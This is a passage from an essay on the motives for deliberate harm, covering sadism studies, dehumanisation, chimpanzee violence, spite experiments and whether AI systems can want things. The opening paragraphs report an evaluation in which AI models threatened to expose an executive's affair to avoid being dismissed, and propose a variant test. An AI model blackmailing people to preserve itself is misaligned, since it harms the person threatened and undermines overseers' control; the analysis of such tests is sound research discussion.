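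Learning from ratings explains the blackmail less well than it explains the therapy chatbot's behaviour, because the blackmail scenario gave the models no ratings. Anthropic's researchers reported that some models described the affair as leverage in their written reasoning and recognised that using it was wrong. Whether they intended harm is a separate question. A more modest explanation is that the models continued a familiar plot about a secret affair and a looming dismissal, without understanding the executive's fears.

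Tests of this kind may also be losing their usefulness. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) tried a new way of prompting recent models to reason about moral dilemmas. It reports that tests for this sort of misbehaviour were saturated with or without the new prompting, so the scores could not show whether it helped.

A different scenario could show whether a model understands the executive's fears or is only continuing a familiar plot. In this version, the emails show that he has already told his wife and the board about the affair but is terrified of his daughter learning about an old conviction. If the model threatens to reveal the conviction instead of the affair, it has worked out what he fears, whereas if it still threatens to reveal the affair, it is following the plot.

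## Why someone would want another to suffer

A blackmailer who threatens to reveal an affair needs his victim to be afraid, but he would be just as pleased if the victim paid without worrying. A jilted lover who reveals the same affair may want only the distress it causes. Both know what the victim fears, so the difference must be in their motives.

### Five motives for harm

People deliberately harm one another for gain, for revenge, as punishment, out of spite, and for the pleasure of seeing someone suffer. These motives often mix, but they differ in what they require of the victim.

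| Motive | Does the agent want the victim to suffer? | As a means or an end? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Only if the plan works through pain or fear | Means |
| Revenge | Yes | End, though the victim should usually also know why |
| Punishment | Usually | Means, if the aim is to deter or reform; end, if the aim is to give offenders what they deserve |
| Spite | Not necessarily, since a loss may be enough | The loss is the end |
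| Pleasure in suffering | Yes | Usually an end |

A thief who snatches a purse would rather have found it on a bench, so the owner's distress is a side effect. The burglars who held a housewife over a fire needed her pain to make her talk, but presumably they wouldn't have hurt her if they could have found her goods without her help.

Revenge and punishment are both responses to something the victim did or is supposed to have done. An avenger has a personal grievance, which a judge may not have. A judge who only wants to deter other people could achieve that by convincingly faking the offender's suffering, but one who thinks offenders deserve to suffer would want the suffering to be real. An avenger may feel cheated even by real suffering if the victim blames it on bad luck.

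Spite means making someone else worse off when doing so harms oneself or brings no benefit. A worker might give up his own place at a conference so that his colleague loses hers, and be content even if she never finds out what she missed. Experiments on spite in chimpanzees test whether they want to deprive another chimpanzee, not whether they want to cause it pain.

A sadist may want suffering only as a means to his own enjoyment, or he may want it as an end. Suppose a pill could give him exactly the same enjoyment. The suffering is only a means if he would take the pill and leave his victim alone, but it is an end if he would refuse the pill because he wants her really to suffer. The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler argued that people enjoy getting most things because they already wanted them. If that holds for sadists too, the desire for suffering comes before the pleasure.

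### Distress as a brake and as an attraction

For most people, seeing someone suffer is a reason to stop hurting them. The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism", an idea he took from studies of animals that break off an attack when the opponent submits. In his account, a sad face or the sound of crying interrupts the attacker and makes him feel bad. A child who repeatedly hits her brother and sees him cry learns to associate the two, until even the thought of hitting him feels bad.

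Blair thought the mechanism was weak in psychopathic people, so he expected them to see little difference between hurting someone and breaking a convention, such as the rule against talking in class. In a small study, psychopathic offenders did draw this distinction less sharply than other offenders. But they treated both as seriously wrong, whereas Blair had expected them to play down the harm. They may have been trying to make a good impression.

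Distress signals cannot be the only restraint, because people can feel bad about killing animals that don't cry. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), for example, reports an experiment with a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds. In any case, losing a restraint doesn't give anyone a motive, so a mugger who is unmoved by his victim's cries still needs a reason to rob him, such as wanting his wallet.

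Being indifferent to others' suffering is also different from enjoying it. Siamro and Jordan (2025) note in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* that empathy is a surprisingly weak predictor of aggression, perhaps because low scores on empathy tests mostly reflect indifference. They developed a questionnaire on counter-empathy, the tendency to respond to others' feelings with the opposite feeling. It covers pleasure at others' misfortunes (schadenfreude), displeasure at their good fortune, and "affective sadism", the enjoyment of making unhappy people feel worse or spoiling the mood of happy ones.

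In five samples of Canadians and Americans, average schadenfreude scores ranged from 2.25 to 3.08 on a seven-point scale. Average affective sadism scores ranged from 1.26 to 1.38, close to the minimum. People more readily admit to enjoying videos of other people's mishaps than to kicking someone who is down, though they may be less honest about the kicking.

Ainslie, the psychiatrist who doubted that cats are cruel, used the term "negative empathy" for savouring a victim's suffering. He distinguished it from unemotional cruelty and from the thrill of hunting or battle. In his view it can be a form of self-control, because sympathizing with people who have given in to a temptation makes the temptation harder to resist. A man struggling to stay sober might find that pity for a drunk weakens his resolve, and that cruelty is an easier way to protect it. This could explain why some people pick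 on those who have traits they fear in themselves. It doesn't explain as well why anyone would torment a stranger who doesn't tempt them.

### Experiments on everyday sadism

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested whether people who say they enjoy hurting others will do so when given the chance. In the first study, 71 psychology students chose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill received three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and had to drop them into a coffee grinder. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

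About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and another 27% chose to help. Killing was more common among students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty. An increase of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, after the researchers controlled for gender, fear of bugs, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people coldly). Without the controls for gender and fear of bugs, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

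Among high scorers, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who hadn't. But the students had chosen their own tasks, so the killing may not have caused the difference.

In the second study, 71 participants believed they were playing a reaction-time game against a student in another room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent did not exist and always set the noise to zero, so participants had nothing to avenge. Among the 32 participants for whom sending a blast took no effort, those with higher sadism or psychopathy scores tended to send stronger blasts (correlations of 0.57 and 0.62, respectively).

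The other 39 participants could send a blast only after counting how often a particular letter appeared in a passage of nonsense text. Sadism correlated at 0.40 with the number of times they did this, and psychopathy at 0.22. These results are too weak to support Buckels and colleagues' conclusion that, of the people with these dark traits, only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. The gap between the two correlations could easily be chance in such a small group, and the effect of sadism was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) once the analysis included the other traits.

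Gain and revenge don't explain the blasts, but we don't know whether anyone sent them to make the opponent suffer. Some participants may have enjoyed the power, or just the noise. Siamro and Jordan cite evidence that people high in everyday sadism tend to attack whether or not the target looks distressed, so the victim's feelings may matter less to them than the attack. A study could test this by telling participants that the opponent has taken off her headphones, because someone who wanted her to suffer would then stop counting letters.

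### The dispute over dehumanisation

People who commit atrocities often call their victims rats, vermin or beasts. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks many of them mean it. In *Real Dehumanization* (2025), he argues that to dehumanise people is to conceive of them as creatures with less intrinsic value than human beings. He holds that people have strong inhibitions against killing one another, and that dehumanisation disables these inhibitions, as do intoxicants and long-range weapons.

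Sceptics reply that much cruelty makes sense only if the victim is human. In *The mirage of a “paradox” of dehumanization*, Kronfeldner (2024) traces this reply to Leo Kuper's 1989 discussion of the Aché, an indigenous people in Paraguay. Their attackers likened them to rabid rats but sold Aché girls into prostitution, which nobody would do with rats. Johannes Lang argued in 2010 that wanting to humiliate someone depends on acknowledging "a thinking, feeling presence" in them.

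The philosopher Kate Manne's main example is Elliot Rodger, who carried out the 2014 Isla Vista killings in California after vowing revenge on women for refusing him sex and love. As Tarasenko-Struc explains in *Humanism*, Manne thinks Rodger never doubted that these women had minds of their own, and that he hated them for using their independence in ways that frustrated him. The psychologist Paul Bloom adds that the thrill of treating people as vermin lies in knowing that they are not vermin. Philosophy Talk's *Toppling the Dehumanization Thesis* quotes his conclusion that "our best and our worst tendencies" arise from seeing others as human.

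Kronfeldner reconstructs the sceptics' argument. Applied to humiliation, it runs:

1. Humiliating someone involves recognising that person as human.
2. Nobody can consistently recognise someone as human and also regard them as less than human.
3. So people who humiliate those they call vermin don't really believe that they are vermin.

### Harm for gain and harm as desert

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) use five online experiments to compare violence that people commit to get something with violence that they think the victim deserves. They argue that dehumanisation should make the first kind easier by dulling sympathy but should not encourage the second, because someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can suffer and understand why. They cite a 2014 study by Funk and others, which found that punishment is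 satisfying if the offender responds to the message behind it.

Rai and colleagues measured dehumanisation by how far people denied that victims could plan, feel pain, love or hate. In the first experiment, with 187 participants, those who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals (r = −0.39). But their approval of killing murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to how human they thought those people were (r = −0.01). The second experiment, with 101 participants, was about drone strikes. Those who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians showed more support for strikes that killed civilians, but there was no such link for strikes that killed ISIS terrorists.

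In the third experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would get $2 million for it, and others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read about John, aged 29, who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The table shows how willing they were to break his thumb, on a scale from 1 to 7.

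| Reason for breaking his thumb | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The description made a significant difference only when money was the reason, but the evidence that its effect depended on the reason was marginal (p = 0.086). This was the only one of the five experiments to test whether dehumanising a victim makes people more willing to harm him, and it used a mild form of dehumanisation, leaving out the man's name and character.

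The last two experiments tested the reverse effect. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated him as less human than people who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46). Those who imagined pricking an evil stranger as a punishment did not rate him as less human. When the evil stranger was asleep, people who imagined punishing him rated him as more human than those who didn't (3.60 against 2.98), perhaps because punishing someone seems pointless unless he has a mind to notice it.

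Some of the harm that Rai and colleagues call instrumental is unintended. Shoppers don't need sweatshop workers to suffer, and a drone strike on terrorists succeeds just as well if the civilians nearby survive. Those harms are side effects, while the broken thumb is a means, because the money depends on it. Much of the evidence therefore concerns people's willingness to tolerate suffering rather than to cause it. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* offers some support for the same idea, since people who came to see animals as more capable of feeling were less inclined to harm them for gain, though some of the overall effects in that study may have been zero.

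Other studies have found that people do dehumanise wrongdoers. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who felt more anger and disgust at an offender also dehumanised him more. In *‘It’s not just immoral!’* (2025), people rated a wrongdoer as less "evolved" the more harm his behaviour did. These results conflict with Rai and colleagues' only if dehumanisation means the same thing in each study. An outraged person could think of a murderer as an animal without doubting that he can feel pain. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al*, answered critics who found their definition too narrow by calling its precision a strength.

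### How defenders of dehumanisation reply

Smith argues that people can see a victim as both human and less than human. They believe the victim is human because they can see it, and less than human because a supposed authority says so. His example is Maria, who took part in a mob attack that killed three Roma men in the Romanian village of Hadareni in 1993. She told a reporter that the Roma were "not really people", but also that they were criminals, which only people can be. Smith compares victims seen this way to werewolves, which are more horrifying than wolves because they are also human. He thinks that seeing victims in this contradictory way inspires the worst cruelty.

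Smith also gives less ambiguous testimony, since a sceptic can say that Maria was only being insulting. One example is Wilhelm Bayer, a doctor charged over the killing of 56 disabled children under the Nazis. Bayer argued that he could not have committed a crime against humanity because the children were not human beings. He had an obvious reason to say so, but Smith points out that people had described disabled children as not human for centuries.

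*The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that people often mean dehumanising statements literally. It combined earlier studies with 128,022 participants and surveyed another 3,773 people across four violent conflicts. Dehumanisation predicted support for violence separately from dislike, and an experiment with 753 Americans indicated that it can also increase that support. Landry and colleagues think dehumanisation can make violence seem righteous by making the victims look beyond reform, so they dispute Rai and colleagues' claim that it plays no part in moral violence. Their studies measured support for violence, which is much more common than violence itself.

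Ben Phillips avoids the contradiction by distinguishing two senses of "human". In *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, Phillips asked 413 people to rate how natural certain statements sounded, from 1 to 7. One was that Jim, a serial killer who tortures his victims, is biologically human but in a deeper sense "not a true human". It averaged 4.41, compared with 3.28 for the same statement about an equally evil alien. The statement that a kind alien is a true human after all averaged 4.71. The scores for Jim and the kind alien are only a little above the midpoint, but the results suggest that people sometimes use "human" to mean a member of the species and sometimes to mean someone with a deep commitment to doing right.

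Bloom objected that on this account, thinking badly enough of anyone would count as dehumanising them. Phillips answered him in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human* by showing that "true human" doesn't simply mean "admirable human". In the study, 204 people compared Michael, who has never done anything wrong, with William, who tries to be good and sometimes fails. They rated Michael closer to the ideal human but William more of a true human (83.8 against 64.8 out of 100).

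Kronfeldner thinks that both of the sceptics' premises can fail, depending on the case. Someone can treat, describe or think of people as less than human, and doing one doesn't guarantee doing the others. "Human" can refer to membership of a group, to capacities such as reason, or to moral standing. The men who sold Aché girls could have known that the girls belonged to their own species and still thought that the girls lacked reason or rights. In her view, Manne and Phillips disagree largely because Manne requires a perpetrator to deny the victim's humanity in every sense, while Phillips requires only one.

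Tarasenko-Struc disputes even Manne's own example, pointing out that Rodger calls women beasts in his memoir and says they are incapable of morality or rational thought. This is evidence against the claim that he saw them as fully human, although he may have written it to degrade them.

The two sides disagree less about cruelty than the argument suggests. Smith's dehumanised victims are seen as less valuable than other people but may be seen as extraordinarily intelligent, and Phillips's Jim has a bad character. Neither description implies an inability to feel. People are sometimes cruel to dogs, so a cruel person needs to believe only that the victim can suffer, not that the victim is human. The sceptics' argument is stronger for humiliation and punishment, which also require a victim who understands what is happening.

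### Whether malice requires feeling

It is less clear whether someone must have feelings to want another to suffer. One reason to think they must is that people learn what pain is by feeling it. A being that had never felt anything might know only that blows cause pain and that crying follows. It could then aim only at the signs of pain, as Peter does when he hits other children to make them cry.

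Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, but they can still learn that it is a state others hate and will do almost anything to end. Such a person could want an enemy to be in that state, and would not be satisfied if the enemy only faked his screams. He would know fear and grief from experience, while a being without feelings would know all suffering only by description. But someone blind from birth knows colours only by description, and she can still want a red front door and complain if the painter makes it green.

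If malice means enjoying another's suffering, a being without feelings can't be malicious. This is a better argument that malice requires feeling, but people can want others to suffer without enjoying it. Medea could have been miserable throughout and still have wanted Jason to grieve. A juror who thinks that a murderer deserves to suffer may dread having to watch. If Butler was right that enjoyment usually depends on an existing desire, the desire might exist without the enjoyment.

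On the opposing view, wanting someone to suffer is just having a goal about that person's state. Ward and colleagues test for intention by checking whether the agent would still act if the outcome were certain anyway, with no reference to feelings. A hypothetical being without feelings might plan to make someone suffer, try another way if the first fails, keep going if the person only pretends to suffer, and stop once the suffering is certain. If it gets nothing else out of this, it seems to be aiming at suffering as an end.

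The imagined being never feels better or worse, but it can think of someone's suffering and plan to bring it about. This seems to be enough for deliberate harm, whether or not it is enough for malice. A critic could object that nothing can matter to such a being, so it only acts as if it wanted something, much as a thermostat has a goal but doesn't want the room to be warm. That may be true of wanting in the fullest sense, but a thermostat can't think of suffering or plan to cause it.

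Some of the five motives depend on feeling more than others. A being without feelings could harm someone for gain, punish according to a rule, or act from spite, which would require only a preference for another's loss. It could also pay back injuries, but without resentment this would be revenge only in a limited sense. It could not take pleasure in anyone's suffering. But if Blair is right, it would also lack one of the main things that stop people from hurting each other, because a victim's distress would not make it feel bad.

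## Whether apes harm others on purpose

Jane Goodall, who began studying wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania in 1960, came to believe that only humans are capable of evil. In *Can animals be evil?*, an interview with Why Are We Here?, she said that people can think about a harm beforehand and then inflict it knowing what it does. She defined torture as a planned intention to cause mental or physical pain, and she doubted that any other animal was capable of it. But she called some chimpanzee behaviour cruel and said that chimpanzees, like people, had a "terrible, dark streak".

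Goodall's standard for evil requires planning, an aim of causing pain and an understanding of what pain is. An ape could fall short of this standard and still harm others deliberately, for example by setting out to cripple a rival without having planned the attack or having any idea of what the rival feels. The evidence that apes aim to injure each other is much better than the evidence that they want each other to suffer.

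### Killings at Gombe and Ngogo

In the early 1970s the chimpanzees Goodall was studying split into two groups. In 1974 males from the northern group killed Godi, a male from the other group. Over the next four years they killed six more males and took over the other group's territory. Serra's *'Hostilities began in an extremely violent way'* quotes Goodall's memories of the attacks. Rodolf, usually a mild animal, stood upright to throw a four-pound rock at Godi, who was lying on the ground. Figan kept charging and hitting the badly hurt Goliath, one of his childhood heroes. Goodall also mentioned in the interview that attackers twisted a victim's leg.

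The chimpanzees in these attacks continued to attack rivals who could no longer fight. They would have had no reason to do this if they only wanted to drive the rivals away, which suggests that they meant to injure them. Whether they also meant to kill is less clear, since they often left victims alive to die of their wounds. Either aim required them to know only how bodies get hurt.

A larger conflict took place at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where males on patrol had already killed infants from neighbouring groups and eaten one of them. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports that two clusters within the Ngogo community began avoiding each other in 2015, a year after the deaths of several males who may have held it together. By 2018 the clusters had become separate groups, a Western one with 83 chimpanzees and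 a Central one with 107. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026) reports that over the next seven years the Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) reports four more killings in 2025 and 2026, of two males and two infants, which brings the total to 28. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that another 14 Central males disappeared during the study without having looked ill, so the real figure may be higher.

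The attackers knew their victims. A photograph from 2013 shows two males, Morton and Garrison, sitting together as friends. They ended up in different groups, and members of Garrison's group killed Morton in 2024 (Dunn, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, 2026). Aaron Sandel, who led the research, told ASU News that the new group identities had overridden years of cooperation (*Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'*, 2026). This makes personal revenge an unlikely motive for most of the killings. The documented attacks also all went in one direction, which does not look like two groups avenging their dead, and the infant victims could hardly have wronged their attackers.

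None of this shows that the attackers enjoyed their victims' pain, and what chimpanzees do to corpses is a reason to doubt it. In 2013 several males at Fongoli in Senegal killed Foudouko, a deposed leader who had been trying to rejoin the group. The next day, Serra writes, the killers dragged his body about, bit it all over, tore off the genitals and ate some of the flesh. A corpse doesn't scream or flinch, so chimpanzees evidently do such things even when there are no signs of suffering to reward them. This doesn't rule out cruelty towards the living, since people also mutilate the bodies of enemies they would have liked to see suffer.

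### Evolved competition

Many researchers think chimpanzees kill because killing helped their ancestors reproduce. Others used to blame human disturbance, such as logging or hunting. Michael Wilson and his colleagues compared the two explanations using records from many research sites. Scientific American's *Why Chimpanzees Kill* describes their early results, which covered 86 killings across 17 communities. Most of the killers were groups of males, and most of the victims were males or infants from outside the community. Communities with more males killed more often, while human disturbance made no apparent difference. The community at Ngogo had the least disturbance and the most killings. The team's full study, published in 2014, covered 152 known or suspected killings and reached the same conclusion.

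There is now direct evidence that killing neighbours can increase a chimpanzee community's reproductive success. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, published in November 2025, compares the Ngogo community before and after it killed many of its neighbours and expanded its territory, which happened before the community itself split. After the expansion, females had more births and more of their infants survived. Better access to food probably explains the additional births, and the weakened neighbours may also have been less able to kill Ngogo infants. The study covers only one community and one expansion, so something else might have contributed.

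Even if killing evolved because it brings land and food, an attacker need not be thinking of either. De Waal similarly points out that a vine that smothers a tree benefits from doing so but can't be selfish, because it has no intentions. A chimpanzee presumably has intentions, but they could differ from the benefit that evolution favoured, just as people often want sex without wanting children. Evolution might have produced males who want territory and kill to get it, or it might equally have produced males who simply want to hurt outsiders whenever they can do so safely. The harm is a means in the first case and an end in the second, but it is deliberate in both, so the evolutionary explanation is compatible with the claim that apes harm each other on purpose.

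Chimpanzee killings don't seem to be just aggression that has got out of hand. If they were, chimpanzees should be more aggressive than bonobos, which hardly ever kill one another. Yet *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, a 2026 comparison of zoo groups, found the two species about equally aggressive overall. Bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive. Zoo groups never meet rival groups, so the comparison can't show how either species would treat outsiders. In the wild, bonobos often spend long periods peacefully with rival groups. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026) describes an exception, but it also says that clear evidence of such violence in bonobos has been lacking. Chimpanzees seem to differ from bonobos more in whom they attack, and when, than in how easily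 they become aggressive.

### The hen and the goat

While interviewing Goodall, the physicist Ard Louis told her about a chimpanzee his family kept when he was a child. Once, the chimpanzee sat quietly until some chicks came close, then grabbed one and killed it by playing with it too roughly. When the mother hen approached, he held out the dead chick to draw her nearer and tried to grab her. Another time, he carried a young goat up a tree, wrung its neck and poked out its eyes. Louis thought both acts cruel. Goodall attributed the killing of the goat to curiosity and agreed that teasing the hen was "a funny game" to the chimpanzee.

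The chick's death sounds like an accident. With the hen, the chimpanzee clearly acted on purpose, using her attachment to the chick. He may only have noticed that she came when he held it out. If so, he was trying to catch her or keep the game going, and her distress was incidental. Curiosity explains the poking of the goat's eyes well, because it could no longer hurt the goat. It explains the wrung neck less well, unless he was trying to keep the animal still.

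Louis was three or four at the time, and his account already contains a theory about what the chimpanzee wanted. He remembers the chimpanzee "pretending to mind his own business". An anecdote like this can show that a chimpanzee is able to lure a hen with her chick, but not why he did it, because nobody changed the circumstances to see what he would do. It would help to know whether he lost interest in a hen that came over calmly. De Waal's story of captive chimpanzees that lured chickens with bread and poked them with wire makes Louis's more believable but leaves the motive just as uncertain. The reports from Gombe and Ngogo are much stronger evidence of what happened, since trained observers recorded many attacks over many years, but they have the same weakness as evidence of motive.

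### Santino's stones

Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, is a well-known counterexample to Goodall's claim about planning. He used to throw stones at visitors across the moat around his island. In 2009 the zoologist Mathias Osvath reported that Santino gathered the stones in advance. He took them from the moat before the zoo opened and piled them on the side of the island facing the public. He also broke pieces off the island's artificial rock to throw. He was calm while he collected the stones and agitated when he threw them, sometimes hours later, so agitation doesn't easily explain the collecting. He did not stockpile stones in the months when the zoo was closed.

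Visitors learned to back away when they saw Santino, a chimpanzee, with a stone. Osvath and Elin Karvonen reported in 2012 that he then began hiding stones under heaps of hay and behind logs near the visitors' side. This let him throw them without his usual display beforehand, while people were still within range.

Santino may have learned, over years of throwing, that stones lying near the water led to satisfying results, without ever imagining the crowd to come. The hidden stones are harder to explain this way because he began hiding them quite suddenly, but he is one animal, and nobody recorded his whole history. Even if he did plan, his throwing was part of a dominance display, which serves to intimidate. He may have wanted to make people retreat, and known that a stone would do it, without wanting anyone to be in pain. The case weakens the claim that only humans plan their attacks, but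 not the part of Goodall's view that concerns understanding pain.

### Revenge without spite

Experiments can separate motives that look the same in the wild. Keith Jensen and his colleagues first looked for spite, in a 2006 study where a chimpanzee could pull a rope to deliver food either to a neighbour or to an empty room, and got nothing itself. Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006) reports that the chimpanzees did nothing half the time and sent the food to the neighbour and to the empty room a quarter of the time each. Jensen had expected them to be spiteful, but they seemed not to care what the neighbour got.

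Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, then gave chimpanzees a way to retaliate. Two chimpanzees sat in facing cages with food on a wheeled table between them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In some ways, chimps found to behave better than humans*. One could pull the table to its own side, and the other could pull a rope that collapsed the table and put the food out of both animals' reach. The rates below come from Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* and Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment*.

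| Situation of the chimpanzee holding the rope | How often it collapsed the table |
|---|---|
| It is eating the food itself | Almost never |
| It can see the food but not reach it | About 30% |
| It can't reach the food and another chimpanzee is eating it | About 30% |
| Another chimpanzee has stolen the food | 50% |

The two middle rows are the test for spite. Chimpanzees collapsed the table fairly often in both situations, probably from frustration, but about equally often whether or not they saw another chimpanzee eating. Theft raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. It seems to have mattered who took the food, because one of the comparisons was with a person taking it and giving it to the other chimpanzee, which left the loser just as badly off as a theft did.

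Jensen said that robbed chimpanzees "became exploding black balls of rage", so they may have been pulling whatever was within reach out of anger. A chimpanzee that wants the thief to lose the food should leave the rope alone once the thief has finished eating, whereas one that is merely furious should pull it anyway.

*Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (Benozio, House and Tomasello, 2023) describes an experiment suggesting that apes retaliate. Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos each watched a partner choose between food for both of them and food only for itself. The researchers had rigged the apparatus so that the partner seemed to choose selfishly twice. The ape then faced the same choice and would get one piece either way, so it gained nothing by leaving the partner without food. After selfish treatment, the apes shared less often than they had before (p = 0.002), and after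 generous treatment they shared more. Withholding a peanut is a very mild harm, but rage seems unlikely to explain it.

Chimpanzees apparently don't punish wrongs against others. In the 2012 experiments described in National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, they did not punish a thief who had robbed someone else. De Waal agreed that they could have done so in that set-up, but he was more cautious about what the result implied. Chimpanzees may behave differently in the wild. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) lists reports of chimpanzees protesting or intervening when others attack infants in their own group. Captive chimpanzees also looked longer at videos of infanticide than at videos of adults fighting.

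### Capuchins that punish good luck

Capuchin monkeys are much less closely related to humans than chimpanzees are, but they seem more spiteful. Kristin Leimgruber, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos tested them with a similar collapsible table. Either the partner pulled the food over to itself or the experimenter moved it there. Yale Daily News reports that the monkeys collapsed the table equally often in both cases, and that an audience of other monkeys made no difference. Leimgruber described the monkeys' attitude as "if I can't have it, no one can" (Hathaway, 2016, *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*).

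According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more* (2016), the monkeys punished only when doing so left a newly lucky partner worse off. The partner's loss therefore seems to have been their aim, and frustration doesn't explain their behaviour as it may explain some of the chimpanzees'.

Biologists often use "spite" more strictly, for acts that reduce the lifetime reproductive success of both parties. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* explains that proven cases in animals are extremely rare, partly because it is hard to show that an act will never pay off later. A capuchin that ruins its partner's meal might get a fairer share next time, but its motive could still be spiteful if it only wants to deprive its partner.

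The capuchins also show that spite requires little insight. Unlike the chimpanzees, they didn't distinguish a thief from a lucky bystander, and they needed only to see who had the food. So a species can be more inclined to harm others than its relatives are while taking less account of what those others did. Chimpanzees seem to be indifferent to others by default. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* found them as likely to perform a simple action when it blocked another's food as when it released it, although they understood what the action did.

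### Paying to watch a beating

An animal that wanted others to suffer might go to some trouble to see it. Mendes, Steinbeis and colleagues tested this in their 2018 paper, *Preschool children and chimpanzees incur costs to watch punishment of antisocial others*. One person gave a chimpanzee food, while another offered food and then took it back. Later a third person came in with an angry face and pretended to beat one of them with a stick while that person cried out. After four seconds the beating moved out of sight. To keep watching, the chimpanzee had to open a heavy sliding door and go into the next room.

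Eight of the 16 chimpanzees opened the door to watch the person who had teased them, and three did so for the generous one. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.032), which the researchers used because they had predicted its direction. Nobody had tried to replicate the result when they published it. When the chimpanzees could beg from both people afterwards, they showed no preference for the generous one. But they had called for longer when the teaser first sat down in front of them, so they probably did remember her.

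In a follow-up with 14 chimpanzees, the two people had been kind or mean to another chimpanzee instead. The researchers found no evidence that the chimpanzees cared which person they watched. That counts against the idea that a beating is just more interesting when the victim has behaved badly, and it fits the finding that chimpanzees retaliate only for themselves. However, the follow-up took place a few months later, and 11 of the chimpanzees had already taken part in the first version.

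Mendes and colleagues are cautious about calling the motive pleasure. The chimpanzees showed no clear sign of it, whereas six-year-old children, who spent tokens to see a puppet beaten, smiled and frowned at once. The chimpanzees might have wanted to see the teaser hurt, or to make sure that she was no longer a threat. They only watched the beating and had no chance to do it themselves.

### Monkeys that went hungry

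The best-known evidence that another animal's distress can keep a primate from harming it comes from monkeys, not apes. In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained 15 rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food. They then wired one chain so that pulling it also gave an electric shock to another monkey in view. Ten of the 15 came to prefer the other chain, although it gave them only half as much food. Two more stopped pulling either chain, one for five days and the other for twelve. Monkeys were more likely to hold back if they knew the victim or had been shocked themselves.

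The monkeys had learned that their own action led to the other's distress, and most gave up food to avoid it. They may have found the sight and sound of a shocked monkey unpleasant, much as Blair thought a crying child interrupts an attacker, without understanding that the monkey was in pain. Having been shocked themselves influenced their behaviour, which could reflect either fear or a kind of fellow feeling. The remaining three seem to have been less easily put off, but for them the shock would have been a side effect of getting food, not their aim.

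Chimpanzees may feel something similar. Mendes and colleagues found that chimpanzees called for longer when the generous person was being beaten than when the teaser was, although they didn't try to leave or to comfort her. Goodall described an adolescent male at Gombe, Spindle, who adopted an unrelated orphan and drew him close at night when he whimpered. If distress can move a chimpanzee to help, it must register with him in some way, though he may not notice or mind it in an enemy.

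That leaves open whether a chimpanzee ever wants an enemy to suffer. A variation on the beating experiment could test this harmlessly, since the blows are faked. The person who had teased the chimpanzee would cry out in some trials and take the same blows without showing pain in others. Chimpanzees that wanted only to see her attacked should open the door about equally often in both, but those that wanted her to suffer should open it more often when she seems to be in pain.

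## Whether AI systems could intend or want harm

People dispute whether AI systems want anything at all, whereas few doubt that chimpanzees want things, even if it is hard to find out what. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, which chimpanzees cannot do. But a written reason is evidence of an intention only if the system has intentions, and philosophers disagree about what having intentions requires.

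### The case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that on most theories of the mind, some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the language agent, which combines a language model with a program that stores observations and makes plans. In 2023 Park and others put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept a file of English sentences about what it had seen and what it wanted, and used the model every night to plan the next day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

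Under most theories of desire, this agent wanted to hold a party. Some define a desire as an internal state that represents a result and causes behaviour that promotes it, and the sentence in the agent's file does both. Others require only that the agent tends to act in ways that would bring the result about, or that its behaviour makes sense as a rational attempt to do so.

The exceptions are theories that tie desire to experience. On one such theory, to want a party is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems there will be one, so a system without consciousness could not want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without any pleasure. They add that we could probably tell that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

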